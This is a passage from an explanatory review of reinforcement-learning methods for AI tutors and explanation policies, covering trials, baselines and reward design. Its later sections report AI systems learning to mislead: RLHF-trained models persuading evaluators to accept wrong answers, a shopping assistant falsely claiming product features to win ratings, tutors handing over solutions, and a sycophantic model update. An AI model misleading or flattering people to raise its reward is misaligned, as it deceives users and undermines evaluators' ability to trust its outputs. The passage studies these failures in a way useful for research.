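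In the post-test, the student can still read its own two statements, and it solves the new problem in 11 of 16 attempts, or 0.6875. The gain is (0.6875 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. The tutor's visible turns were short, but it reasoned for 256 tokens before the first question and 768 before the second. The second amount is half over budget, so efficiency is

(256 × 1 + 768 × 0.8) ÷ 1,024 = 0.85

The dialogue passes both gates and earns 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

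Suppose instead that the tutor began by explaining that m² − 2m equals 7, so the answer is 8, and the student wrote this down in its own words. The student's notes would be almost as useful as before, and the gain could easily be 0.5 again, because hiding the tutor's words doesn't remove what the student has copied from them. Only the handover gate lowers this dialogue's reward, by replacing it with −0.2.

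### What happened without the gates

Macina and colleagues tested this by training tutors with 4 billion parameters and leaving out one part of the method at a time. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model scored the tutor's next turn higher than a human teacher's in dialogues from the MathDial collection.

| Version | Gain on the new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
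|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Untrained | 0.10 | 17% (unreliable) | 30% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as with them. The simulated student's gain was practically the same, so that measure alone gave no reason to prefer either tutor. Macina and colleagues conclude that making handover useless isn't enough, because training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward.

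The benefit of hiding the tutor's words is harder to judge. The tutor trained without this step often used up its token limit on private reasoning, so 27% of its turns reached the student blank, and a blank turn can't give anything away. Each version was also trained only once and at one size, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between runs.

Some of the gain had little to do with tutoring. The untrained tutor's turns were blank 70% of the time, yet its student gained 0.10. Two other 7-billion-parameter tutors gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues, and their students gained 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. A designer could measure this part by pairing the student with a silent tutor, then subtract it from the reward.

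The simulated student seems to benefit as much from copied reasoning as from reasoning it worked out itself, but people may learn less from being told. If so, a post-test on people would favour the tutor trained with the gates over the one trained without them, and a reward based on that test might depend less on the gates. A trial could randomly assign students to the two tutors and then test them without help; the simulation predicts almost no difference in scores.

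Handover rates also depend heavily on the definition, so rates from different studies are not comparable. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that their untrained tutor gave away the solution in 29% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues measured 93% for the same model, using a different judge and different instructions.

### How the trained tutors behaved

Macina and colleagues used the same settings to train tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. On MathDial, training raised the share of the tutor's turns preferred to the human teacher's from 38% to 82% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 82% to 89% for the largest, but hardly changed it for the 14-billion-parameter model. On dialogues from another collection, Eedi, the largest model's share fell slightly, from 84% to 82%. On MathTutorBench, a broader test of tutoring skills, the largest model scored 0.79, compared with 0.80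 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It revealed the solution in 9% of dialogues, as often as before training.

The TutorMoments benchmark continues tutoring sessions that took place between people. One model plays the student and another judges. The researchers ran the benchmark with a plain prompt and with one that stated the judge's criteria.

| Tutor and prompt | Step-by-step support (0–1) | Pressing for rigour (0–1) | Avoiding too much help (0–1) | Reasoning tokens per turn |
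|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 | about 970 |
| EDUARDO, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 | about 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 | about 370 |
| Untrained, with criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | about 1,100 |
| EDUARDO, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 | about 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | about 770 |

With the plain prompt, training made a large difference. But adding the criteria to the untrained model's prompt had a similar effect, and the untrained model then did better than EDUARDO with the plain prompt on two of the three measures. The clear benefit of training was that EDUARDO reasoned for about a seventh as long, which matters when a student is waiting for a reply.

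The researchers also sorted the tutors' turns in these sessions into 13 types. After training, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the largest model's turns, and turns that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected from the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%, and requests for students to justify their answers rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. In one session, a student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model explained why one sequence qualified and told the student to check that answer, while EDUARDO asked the student for the key difference between the sequences.

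Macina and colleagues describe the rise in requests for justification as a discovery, since such requests aren't explicitly part of the reward. The rise makes sense, because a reason the student writes down remains when the tutor's words are hidden. But the tutor's training instructions also included the claim that students remember best what they put into their own words, and a direction to deepen students' understanding even if they could already solve the problem. The reward may have strengthened a habit that began with these instructions.

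The share of the tutor's turns that set independent work also fell to 0.0%. Good teachers withdraw their help gradually as a student improves, and the benefit appears over several problems. Each training dialogue covered only one problem, so the reward didn't include any benefit to later problems, as if the discount factor γ were 0 from one problem to the next. Training a tutor to withdraw help would require sessions with several problems, ending with one the student does alone.

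EDUARDO was trained only with a model as the learner, which Macina and colleagues list as a limitation. The benchmarks included human teachers' turns and real sessions, but these came from existing records. No person took a test after being tutored by EDUARDO.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding without asking questions. It treats a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over partway through without ruining it. The method trains a "senior" model to solve problems together with a frozen "junior". For each word, one of the two is chosen at random to write it, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the pair tends to get the answer wrong.

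Their senior was a small model specialised in school maths problems. It wrote calculations in a special notation with double angle brackets, which the junior didn't use. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's answers with this notation fell from 99% to 0%. Its accuracy working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. When the researchers trained the senior by itself with the same algorithm, it kept the notation in 99% of its answers, so sharing the work with the junior removed it.

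Accuracy fell further as tandem training continued, but it also fell when the senior trained alone, from 40% to 34%. West and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to their simple learning algorithm, which discarded every wrong solution and so shifted training towards easier problems. Learning from wrong solutions too, and giving less weight to the junior's words, prevented most of the drop in accuracy without bringing the notation back.

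In other runs, the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched to that language within 80 updates, even though the questions were still in English. Tandem training therefore adapts a model to its partner. If the junior doesn't represent the intended readers well, the senior will learn to write for the wrong audience.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to competition maths with GRPO. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training, and the update used only the words the senior wrote. The models switched at word boundaries because with longer units, such as sentences, the senior could keep control by never finishing one. In the test, the models took turns writing one step of reasoning each. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

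| Training | Senior alone | Taking turns with the junior | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for differing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem-trained senior performed about as well alone as the one trained with ordinary GRPO, and almost as well when the junior wrote half the steps. Its reasoning was also about 9% less surprising to the junior, measured per word. Directly penalising differences from the junior also made the senior more compatible, but lowered its own score by five points.

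Jiao and colleagues caution that success doesn't prove the junior understood the senior's reasoning, because the junior may have corrected errors or solved parts of the problem on its own. Both studies used only models as partners. Jiao and colleagues would like to use juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but say that good enough models of people don't yet exist for general tasks.

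### What has been tested on people

Few studies have tested explanations written by a trained policy on people. Of the 88 tutoring studies in Adak and colleagues' review, 15 trained the tutor's policy. Chung and colleagues measured what people learned, but their algorithm chose practice problems, not explanations. Only experts rated Yang and colleagues' chess tutor.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from decision support. It trained a simulator on people's decisions about whether texts were written by a human or an AI, then used the simulator to train a model to write explanations.

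| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% |
| Explanations from a prompted model | 51.2% |
| Explanations trained on a simulator of language models' decisions | 55.2% |
| Explanations trained on a simulator of people's decisions | 63.8% |

Training with a simulator that had learned from people's decisions raised accuracy by almost 14 points over the text alone, compared with 5 points when the simulator had learned from language models' decisions. A language model that read the untrained explanations was right 76.4% of the time, while people's accuracy was close to chance. A designer who tested only on the language model might therefore have concluded that the explanations already worked.

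This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce explanations that improve people's decisions. But the study measured people's accuracy while they had assistance, so they may not have learned to recognise AI-written text themselves.

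## Comparing a learned policy with fixed rules

Many of the policies described so far did better than random choice, an untrained model or one particular rule. A designer also needs to know whether a simpler method would have worked just as well. The bank could show every trainee the explanation with the best average result, or ask an experienced loan officer to write a rule. If either does as well as a learned policy, the bank has no reason to train one.

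### A fair comparison

A learned policy has at least five simpler rivals, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Alternative | What the comparison tests | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation for everyone | Whether adapting helps | Choose it from the training records, before the final test |
| An expert's rule | Whether the data add anything to a teacher's judgement | Let the expert use everything in the state |
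| A rule based on the model's confidence | Whether facts about the user add anything | Set the threshold on the training records |
| Random choice | Whether the choice matters at all | Don't treat a win as a reason to deploy the policy |
| The user's own choice | Whether the system needs to choose | Decide at random who gets to choose |

The first precaution matters because the explanation that scores highest in a final test has usually benefited from luck. If three explanations are equally good and the bank tests each on 392 trainees, the one with the highest score will look about one point better than it is. A learned policy would then have to beat that inflated score.

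Every group should have the same set of explanations to draw from, the same time to study them and the same unassisted post-test. The policies should also have the same information, which they did not have in the exercise-advice experiments.

### When adapting pays

Suppose half of the bank's trainees are novices and half are experts. In a new set of invented figures, explanation A raises a novice's test score by 0.30 and an expert's by 0.05, and explanation B raises a novice's by 0.10 and an expert's by 0.15.

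| Policy | Novices | Experts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Always B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.150 |
| Perfect matching | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Matching that is right 80% of the time | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.195 |

Matching means showing A to novices and B to experts, so the policy has to work out which is which. If it identifies both kinds of user correctly with probability q, the average gain is

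0.075 + 0.15q

This is more than 0.175 only if q is above two thirds. A policy that is right 60% of the time beats random choice but does worse than always showing A, so comparing it only with random choice would lead to the wrong recommendation.

The threshold depends on how much each group stands to lose:

q must exceed (novices' share × A's advantage for them) ÷ (novices' share × A's advantage for them + experts' share × B's advantage for them)

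Here that is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%. If only one trainee in five were an expert, the policy would have to be right 89% of the time.

Psychologists have found a crossover of this kind, called the expertise-reversal effect. Novices tend to learn more from studying worked solutions, while more advanced students learn more from solving problems themselves.

The overall accuracy of a state estimate can hide the errors that matter most. For their Python course, Chung and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a student would be a fast or slow learner in a given module. It was right in 73 of 102 test cases, or 72%, which is above the threshold in the example. But it identified 82% of the fast learners and only 59% of the slow ones. If the bank identified experts and novices at those rates, matching would give an average gain of 0.1748, just under the gain from always showing A.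 With the two rates swapped, the average gain would be 0.186, because mistaking a novice for an expert reduces that student's gain by 0.20, twice as much as the opposite mistake.

A policy can avoid most of this risk by using a probability instead of a label. If p is the probability that the trainee is an expert, A is worth 0.30 − 0.25p on average and B is worth 0.10 + 0.05p, so B is better only when p is above two thirds. A policy that shows B only then can't do worse on average than always showing A, as long as its probabilities are well calibrated. Chung's system similarly used its prediction as a starting probability, which it revised after every problem.

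Better information also helps. Suppose novices have a 30% chance of getting a screening question right and experts have an 80% chance. If the bank shows B to everyone who gets it right, the average gain is 0.185. If it asks two such questions and shows B only to trainees who get both right, the gain is 0.198, which is almost half the improvement perfect matching would bring.

A learned policy can also fail because its model of learners is wrong. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* tested a question-ordering policy on simulated learners who were stronger or weaker than those in its model. The policy performed worse, particularly with weaker learners. A more detailed state made it more robust but, as usual, required more data.

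Even a worthwhile advantage can be hard to confirm. Matching that is right 80% of the time beats always showing A by 0.02, and by the earlier formula an ordinary trial would need about 2,450 people per group to detect that difference. The bank can halve the total number of trainees by first working out which explanation the learned policy would show each one. It can leave out the half who would get A, because both policies would show them the same explanation. B beats A by 0.04 among the other half, so the bank needs to randomise only about 1,225 trainees across both groups, whom it can find by screening about 2,450.

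### What earlier trials found

Researchers have tested learned teaching policies since the 1960s. A 2019 review, the starting point for a survey by Chung and colleagues, covered 41 experiments with people. Most of the policies chose what to teach or practise next. In 21 experiments, a learned policy did significantly better than every baseline. Ten found no significant difference, and in one a baseline did better. Most of the others had mixed results or found a benefit only for weaker students.

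How well learned policies did depended heavily on the task. They clearly did better in 11 of 14 experiments on flashcard-style learning, such as foreign vocabulary, where the designers could draw on good psychological models of forgetting. The category closest to choosing explanations is choosing between types of activity, such as studying a worked example and solving a problem. There, learned policies clearly did better in four of ten experiments and helped only weaker students in another four. They did not clearly do better in any experiment where they had to order topics that build on one another.

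The setting also mattered. A learned policy was significantly better than the baselines in only three of 15 classroom experiments, and it helped only weaker students in four. Students in a classroom differ more in what they already know, whereas the material in laboratory experiments was often new to everyone. Classroom students also learn from teachers and textbooks.

The baselines were often weak. Among the experiments that found a benefit, 71% had compared the learned policy only with random choice or with other learned policies that had no record of working well, as had 35% of the rest. In a few cases, researchers designed the comparison policy to do badly, to find out whether the order of activities mattered. Random choice isn't always a bad policy (it spaces out flashcards quite evenly), but the pattern suggests that some of the successes would have disappeared against a good fixed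 rule.

The survey by Chung's team includes eight later trials of learned policies.

| Subject | Learners | Compared with | Significant benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (Schmucker and colleagues) | 27,268 online students | Random choice | Yes |
| Maths | 3,602 middle-school students | Random choice | No |
| Discrete maths | 180 university students | Random choice | Yes |
| Linear algebra | 1,987 Amazon employees | Learners' own choice | Yes |
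| Data science | 44 online learners | Hand-written rules | Yes, in completion rate |
| Maths | 2,901 British secondary students | Existing teaching | Yes |
| Maths | 265 second-grade pupils | A human expert | Yes |
| Maths | 212 university students | Problems in order of difficulty | No |

Six of the eight found a benefit, but only the last two compared test scores under a learned policy with scores under a fixed order or an expert's choices, and their results disagree. The British trial tested a whole teaching platform, so the policy may not have been responsible. For the Amazon trial, *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* judges the policy favourably on learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. That is reasonable for a company that pays for its employees' time, but it doesn't show that people learned more.

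### A five-month trial in Taipei

The Python trial by Chung and colleagues is stronger than most of these. Its 770 students came from ten high schools, and all had the same lectures and AI tutor during the five-month trial. One group practised on problems in a fixed order, from easy to very hard within each module, while the policy chose the difficulty of each problem for the other group. Because the policy chose practice problems rather than explanations, the result is only indirect evidence about explanation policies.

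A language model counted each student's serious attempts as a measure of progress, leaving out resubmissions that only fixed typing errors or changed the layout. Before each choice, the system simulated the next ten problems and picked the level that would best match a target pace. The researchers had set that pace by hand, using teaching theory and pilot data.

After adjustment for students' backgrounds, the adaptive group scored 0.150 standard deviations higher on the exam than the fixed-order group (standard error 0.067, 95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The difference was about 3.5 marks out of 100, and the fixed-order group averaged 32. Chung's team equates the effect with as much as six to nine months of schooling by dividing it by the typical progress of students in high-performing school systems, which may be a poor guide to a single programming exam.

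| Group | Effect (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Students with some Python skill | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

The difference between beginners and the others was not quite significant (p = 0.066), so the results don't establish that only beginners benefit. The difference between the two kinds of school was far from significant (p = 0.328).

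The overall result also depends on which students are included. The researchers had planned to exclude dropouts and suspected cheats, but they also left out 154 final-year students. These students took a faster course, and because of technical delays the policy worked for only about half of it. Leaving them out is defensible, but including them reduces the effect to 0.114, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

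A fixed order that became difficult sooner would have been a more demanding comparison for the trial and might have closed some of the gap. The fixed order in the simulations gave nine easy problems, then two at each of the three harder levels. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 means always matching the target pace, while the learned policy scored 0.94. But a policy with perfect knowledge of the student chose an average level of 2.56, where 0 is easy and 3 is very hard. Each level of mismatch lowers the score by 0.25, so a rule that always gave very hard problems would have scored about 0.89, ignoring a penalty for starting too hard. The simulations measure only the match with the target, though, and real beginners might have given up under such a rule.

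Planning beyond the next problem added little in the simulations. A version without it scored 0.93, so a contextual bandit might have been enough.

The adaptive group received harder problems on average. To check whether difficulty alone could explain the result, the researchers used the pilot, which had assigned difficulty at random to some students. Harder problems had no significant effect on exam scores overall, and seemed to help students with Python experience more than beginners. This analysis had only 28 students and many control variables, so it is weak evidence against difficulty as the explanation.

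Students in the two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those in the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts. Statistically, these differences account for nearly all of the effect on the exam. If the extra effort helped, a fixed order that kept students working just as hard might have helped too. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assign effort at random, so this analysis can't establish the cause.

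For the part of the trial that concerns explanations, the researchers randomly assigned each student's AI tutor one of three teaching styles: having students explain their reasoning, giving structured practice with immediate feedback, or acting as a "learning buddy". Exam scores did not differ significantly between the styles. The standard errors were about 0.08, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one it found for the order of problems. But it gives no sign that a policy choosing among these styles would have raised scores much.

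### When the system gives reasons for its choices

In *The Impact of Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning on Student Performance* (2023), Sanz Ausin, Maniktala and colleagues studied a choice closer to explanation. Their software teaches university students to write logical proofs. For each training problem, a policy decided whether the student would see a worked solution or solve the problem alone.

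The policy learned offline from the records of 786 earlier students. Its state had 142 features, such as the time per step and the number of wrong steps, and its reward was the rise from pre-test to post-test. A neural network replaced the Q-learning table, because no table could list every combination of 142 features. The expert's rule, designed by an instructor with more than 20 years of experience, alternated worked solutions with problems.

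In autumn 2018, 84 students used either the learned policy or the expert's rule. Students who used the learned policy scored lower on the post-test on average (48.6 compared with 54.0), but the difference was not significant.

In spring 2019, the researchers added a short message to each of the learned policy's decisions, such as "The AI agent thinks you should solve this problem yourself." They compared this version with the expert's rule and with letting students choose.

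| Spring 2019 | Students | Post-test score | Problems to solve | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with messages | 30 | 41.6 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Students' own choice | 30 | 34.2 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Expert's rule | 23 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 7.3 |

The learned policy with messages beat the expert's rule by 0.57 standard deviations (p = 0.046). It did not do significantly better than students' own choices (p = 0.20), and students' own choices did not do significantly better than the expert's rule (p = 0.42).

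Sanz Ausin and colleagues conclude that combining a learned policy with simple explanations can be effective. Their trial can't show that the combination is necessary, because no group received messages under the expert's rule. A message such as "The AI agent thinks you should view this problem as ..." would fit the expert's alternating rule just as well, and a student might take the advice more seriously whichever policy chose it. Comparing the two terms can't show that the combination is necessary either, because students under the same expert's rule averaged 54.0 in one term and 29.4 in the next.

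A better trial would have four groups:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Learned policy | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the two rows shows the effect of the policy, and comparing the two columns shows the effect of the messages. The spring trial had only groups 1 and 4, which differ in both policy and messages.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. With 30 and 23 students, the trial had 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.78 standard deviations, so the estimate of 0.57 is probably too high. The result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing two hypotheses. The post-test score also combined errors with speed, so a student could score higher by working faster.

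The learned policy gave more problems to solve and fewer worked solutions than the expert's rule, so a fixed rule with the same mix would be another simple baseline. Among students under the learned policy, those who saw more worked solutions tended to do worse on the post-test (correlation −0.52). Worked solutions may have been unhelpful, or the policy may have given more of them to students who were already struggling.

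### Choosing a teaching style for each subject

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that chooses how a language-model tutor teaches. The policy chose from 20 prompts, each describing a teaching style, such as encouraging coaching or asking the student to teach the material back. It was a contextual bandit whose state contained the subject and topic but no information about the student, so it adapted only to the lesson.

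In their report, published in June 2026, the reward was an estimate of teaching quality. A language model read each conversation and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the student showed understanding. The reward was a weighted sum of the answers, and the researchers based the weights on how strongly each feature was associated with human-labelled learning outcomes. The reward did not measure student engagement, which the report's title mentions, or learning, and the policy could earn it without any student passing a test.

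In simulation, the policy scored 0.694, significantly higher than the company's existing fixed prompt, which scored 0.647. The researchers then tested the policy live in 656 conversations with 359 Dutch high-school students.

| | Fixed prompt | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching-quality score, simulated students | 0.647 | 0.694 |
| Teaching-quality score, real students | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| Real conversations followed by exercises | 19.6% | 19.1% |

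With real students, the advantage disappeared. When the system picked prompts at random, favouring those the policy rated highly, 28.1% of conversations led to exercises. That difference was not significant, but it does not support relying on the policy's first choice. Among conversations with at least five turns, those using the policy were about three turns shorter. Length did not differ significantly across all conversations, and the policy may have influenced which ones reached five turns.

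The trial provides very little evidence about learning. Chang and colleagues compared accuracy on the exercises between each student's better-rated and worse-rated conversations, and found no significant difference. They did not compare accuracy under the policy with accuracy under the fixed prompt.

The evaluation also lacks a comparison with the best single prompt. By the end of training in simulation, the policy chose the same analytical prompt for 10 of the 13 subjects. Using that prompt for every subject would probably have scored almost as well, and would have shown how much of the simulated gain came from adapting rather than from finding a better prompt.

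### Other reasons to choose a fixed rule

A learned policy is worth building only if its benefits justify the cost of collecting data, training, testing and maintenance. A service with a million students can spread that cost across them and measure small improvements. If the bank hires 200 trainees a year, it would need about 12 years to screen the 2,450 trainees required to confirm a two-point advantage, even with the more efficient design. By then it would surely have replaced the lending model. For an organisation that small, the best single explanation or an expert's rule is usually the sensible choice, unless there is good reason to expect a much larger effect.

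Fixed rules are also easier to inspect. Anyone at the bank can read "show the contrasting case to trainees who score above 80%" and object to it. A table with 64 states takes longer to check, but a person can still read every entry. With 142 features and a neural network, people can only test the policy on examples and look for patterns. Inspection matters most when explanations affect serious decisions, because a regulator may ask why one user received a warning and another didn't.

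A fixed rule is also predictable. If a trainee complains about a confusing explanation, the bank can reproduce exactly what the trainee saw and correct it for everyone. A policy that keeps learning may have changed by then, and one that uses Thompson sampling can show different explanations to two identical users. Teachers and managers also find it easier to prepare people for a system that behaves the same way every week.

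A fixed rule treats everyone equally, in that nobody gets a different explanation because of a questionnaire or a guess about their ability, but it doesn't benefit everyone equally. In the example, novices gain six times as much as experts when everyone is shown A. Matching explanations to users with 80% accuracy raises the experts' average gain from 0.05 to 0.13 and lowers the novices' from 0.30 to 0.26. The overall average improves, but novices whom the policy mistakes for experts gain only 0.10 each. A designer should therefore report results separately for each group and check whether the mistakes fall mainly on people who already have the most difficulty.

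A designer can start with a learned policy and use it to find a fixed rule. Suppose the bank trains a policy and finds that it shows B almost only to trainees who got both screening questions right. The bank can write that down as a rule, test it against always showing A, and switch off the learning algorithm.

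## When the reward rises and understanding does not

Training on a comprehension reward favours whatever raises the test score, whether or not it teaches people. Adak and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. For example, a tutor may hand over the solution, or a simulated user may ignore the explanation. The problem can also occur in other ways, even when the users are real people and nobody gives the answer away.

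### Teaching only the test items

Suppose the bank's test questions all come from a set of car-loan applications in which the model rejects almost everyone with more than one missed payment. The policy may learn to explain every decision by missed payments. Trainees' scores would then rise, but the trainees would learn little about how the model decides home-repair loans, which depend on other facts.

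The sign of this failure is a gain that mostly disappears on a new kind of question (the numbers are invented):

| | Gain on the training test | Gain on home-repair loans | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 30 points | 6 points | 20% |
| Always explanation B | 15 points | 12 points | 80% |

Some loss on unfamiliar questions is normal because they are harder, so the bank should compare the learned policy with a fixed rule. Here the learned policy gets twice the reward of the fixed rule, but users learn half as much from it about new loans.

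To check for this, a designer should hold back entire types of question, because a random selection would share the same pattern as the training questions. The designer also needs a fresh set for the final test, because repeatedly using the held-back questions to choose between versions of the policy gradually turns them into training questions too. Adak and colleagues found that few tutoring studies test transfer at all.

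### Persuading the user

Suppose the bank rewards assisted accuracy, and its model is right on 85% of applications. Trainees can only accept or refuse each application, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

| | Follow the AI when it is right | Follow the AI when it is wrong | Correct decisions, AI wrong 15% of the time | Correct decisions, AI wrong half the time |
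|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 76% | 65% |
| Persuasive explanation | 98% | 95% | 84% | 52% |
| Informative explanation | 85% | 20% | 84% | 83% |

The persuasive and informative explanations earn the same reward on ordinary applications. But persuasive explanations make users agree more with the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, which shows up in a test where the AI is often wrong.

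Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran such a test with people. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to eight science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. (The last column follows from the published accuracy figures.)

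| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. That is a little harsh, since the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but their overall accuracy was the same as with the full reasoning (60.4%). Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

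Rising confidence is another warning sign. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for answers the researchers had assigned, some of them false. People's average confidence on questions they had been unsure about rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, people became more confident with explanations even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

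### Models trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects people who check the language model's answers. The language model either answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a story answer and ten to judge a program.

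After training, evaluators approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
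| Programming, reward imitating the evaluators' checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's outputs as on the original model's, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found serious problems in the story experiments. The model that supplied the reward had no access to the story, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training received a story cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The researchers repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with a newer model, full stories and other fixes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.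 When they put the cut stories back, the newer model improved little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long source either, and that many developers cut texts to save computing power.

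The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training makes models more misleading, but a better guide to the conditions that favour it. If the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it, training can reward little except persuasion. A busy doctor reading an explanation of an unfamiliar diagnosis may have much the same difficulty as the judge in recognising the right answer.

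*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar problem in a shopping assistant trained on satisfaction ratings from a simulated customer. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, training raised the share of replies claiming the feature was present from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant's information showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities the model gave to the facts changed less than its claims did, so training mainly changed what it reported. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case in a public product, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, to the point of validating a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

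### Rating after the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, an earlier paper by much the same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the timing of the rating. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. Their remedy, hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a choice, a model simulates the outcome (for instance, the television lacks the required resolution), and the customer then gives a rating. The assistant can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes, because its words don't affect whether the product has the feature. The simulation may contain errors, but they give the assistant no incentive to distort what it tells the customer.

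They tested the resulting assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a stated requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. Immediate ratings did not reflect the difference between the assistants.

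The remedy has limits. A language model provided the ratings in training, and the human study covered only shopping and used replies written in advance. The outcome was also simple and available at once, whereas the bank may wait years to find out whether someone repays a loan. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not find out that they had missed a good product. Most importantly for an explanation policy, a good outcome is not evidence of understanding, because a customer can follow honest advice and buy a good television without learning anything about televisions.

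### Right on easy cases, misleading on hard ones

A short explanation is often easier to apply than a complete one, and in most cases it may lead to the same prediction. Suppose the bank tells trainees that its model refuses anyone with a missed payment, and they correctly predict 95% of decisions on ordinary applications and 20% on borderline ones. With a fuller explanation, they correctly predict 88% and 70%. If one test application in ten is borderline, the short explanation scores 87.5% and the fuller one 86.2%, so training favours the short one. If half are borderline, the short explanation scores 57.5% and the fuller one 79%.

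Without an explanation, trainees might get 50% of the borderline cases right. The short explanation therefore makes them worse at the cases where they most need to understand the model. The sign to look for is a rising average while the score on hard cases falls below the score without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues' results show that averages can hide such harm, because some explanations misled all five predictors despite an overall gain.

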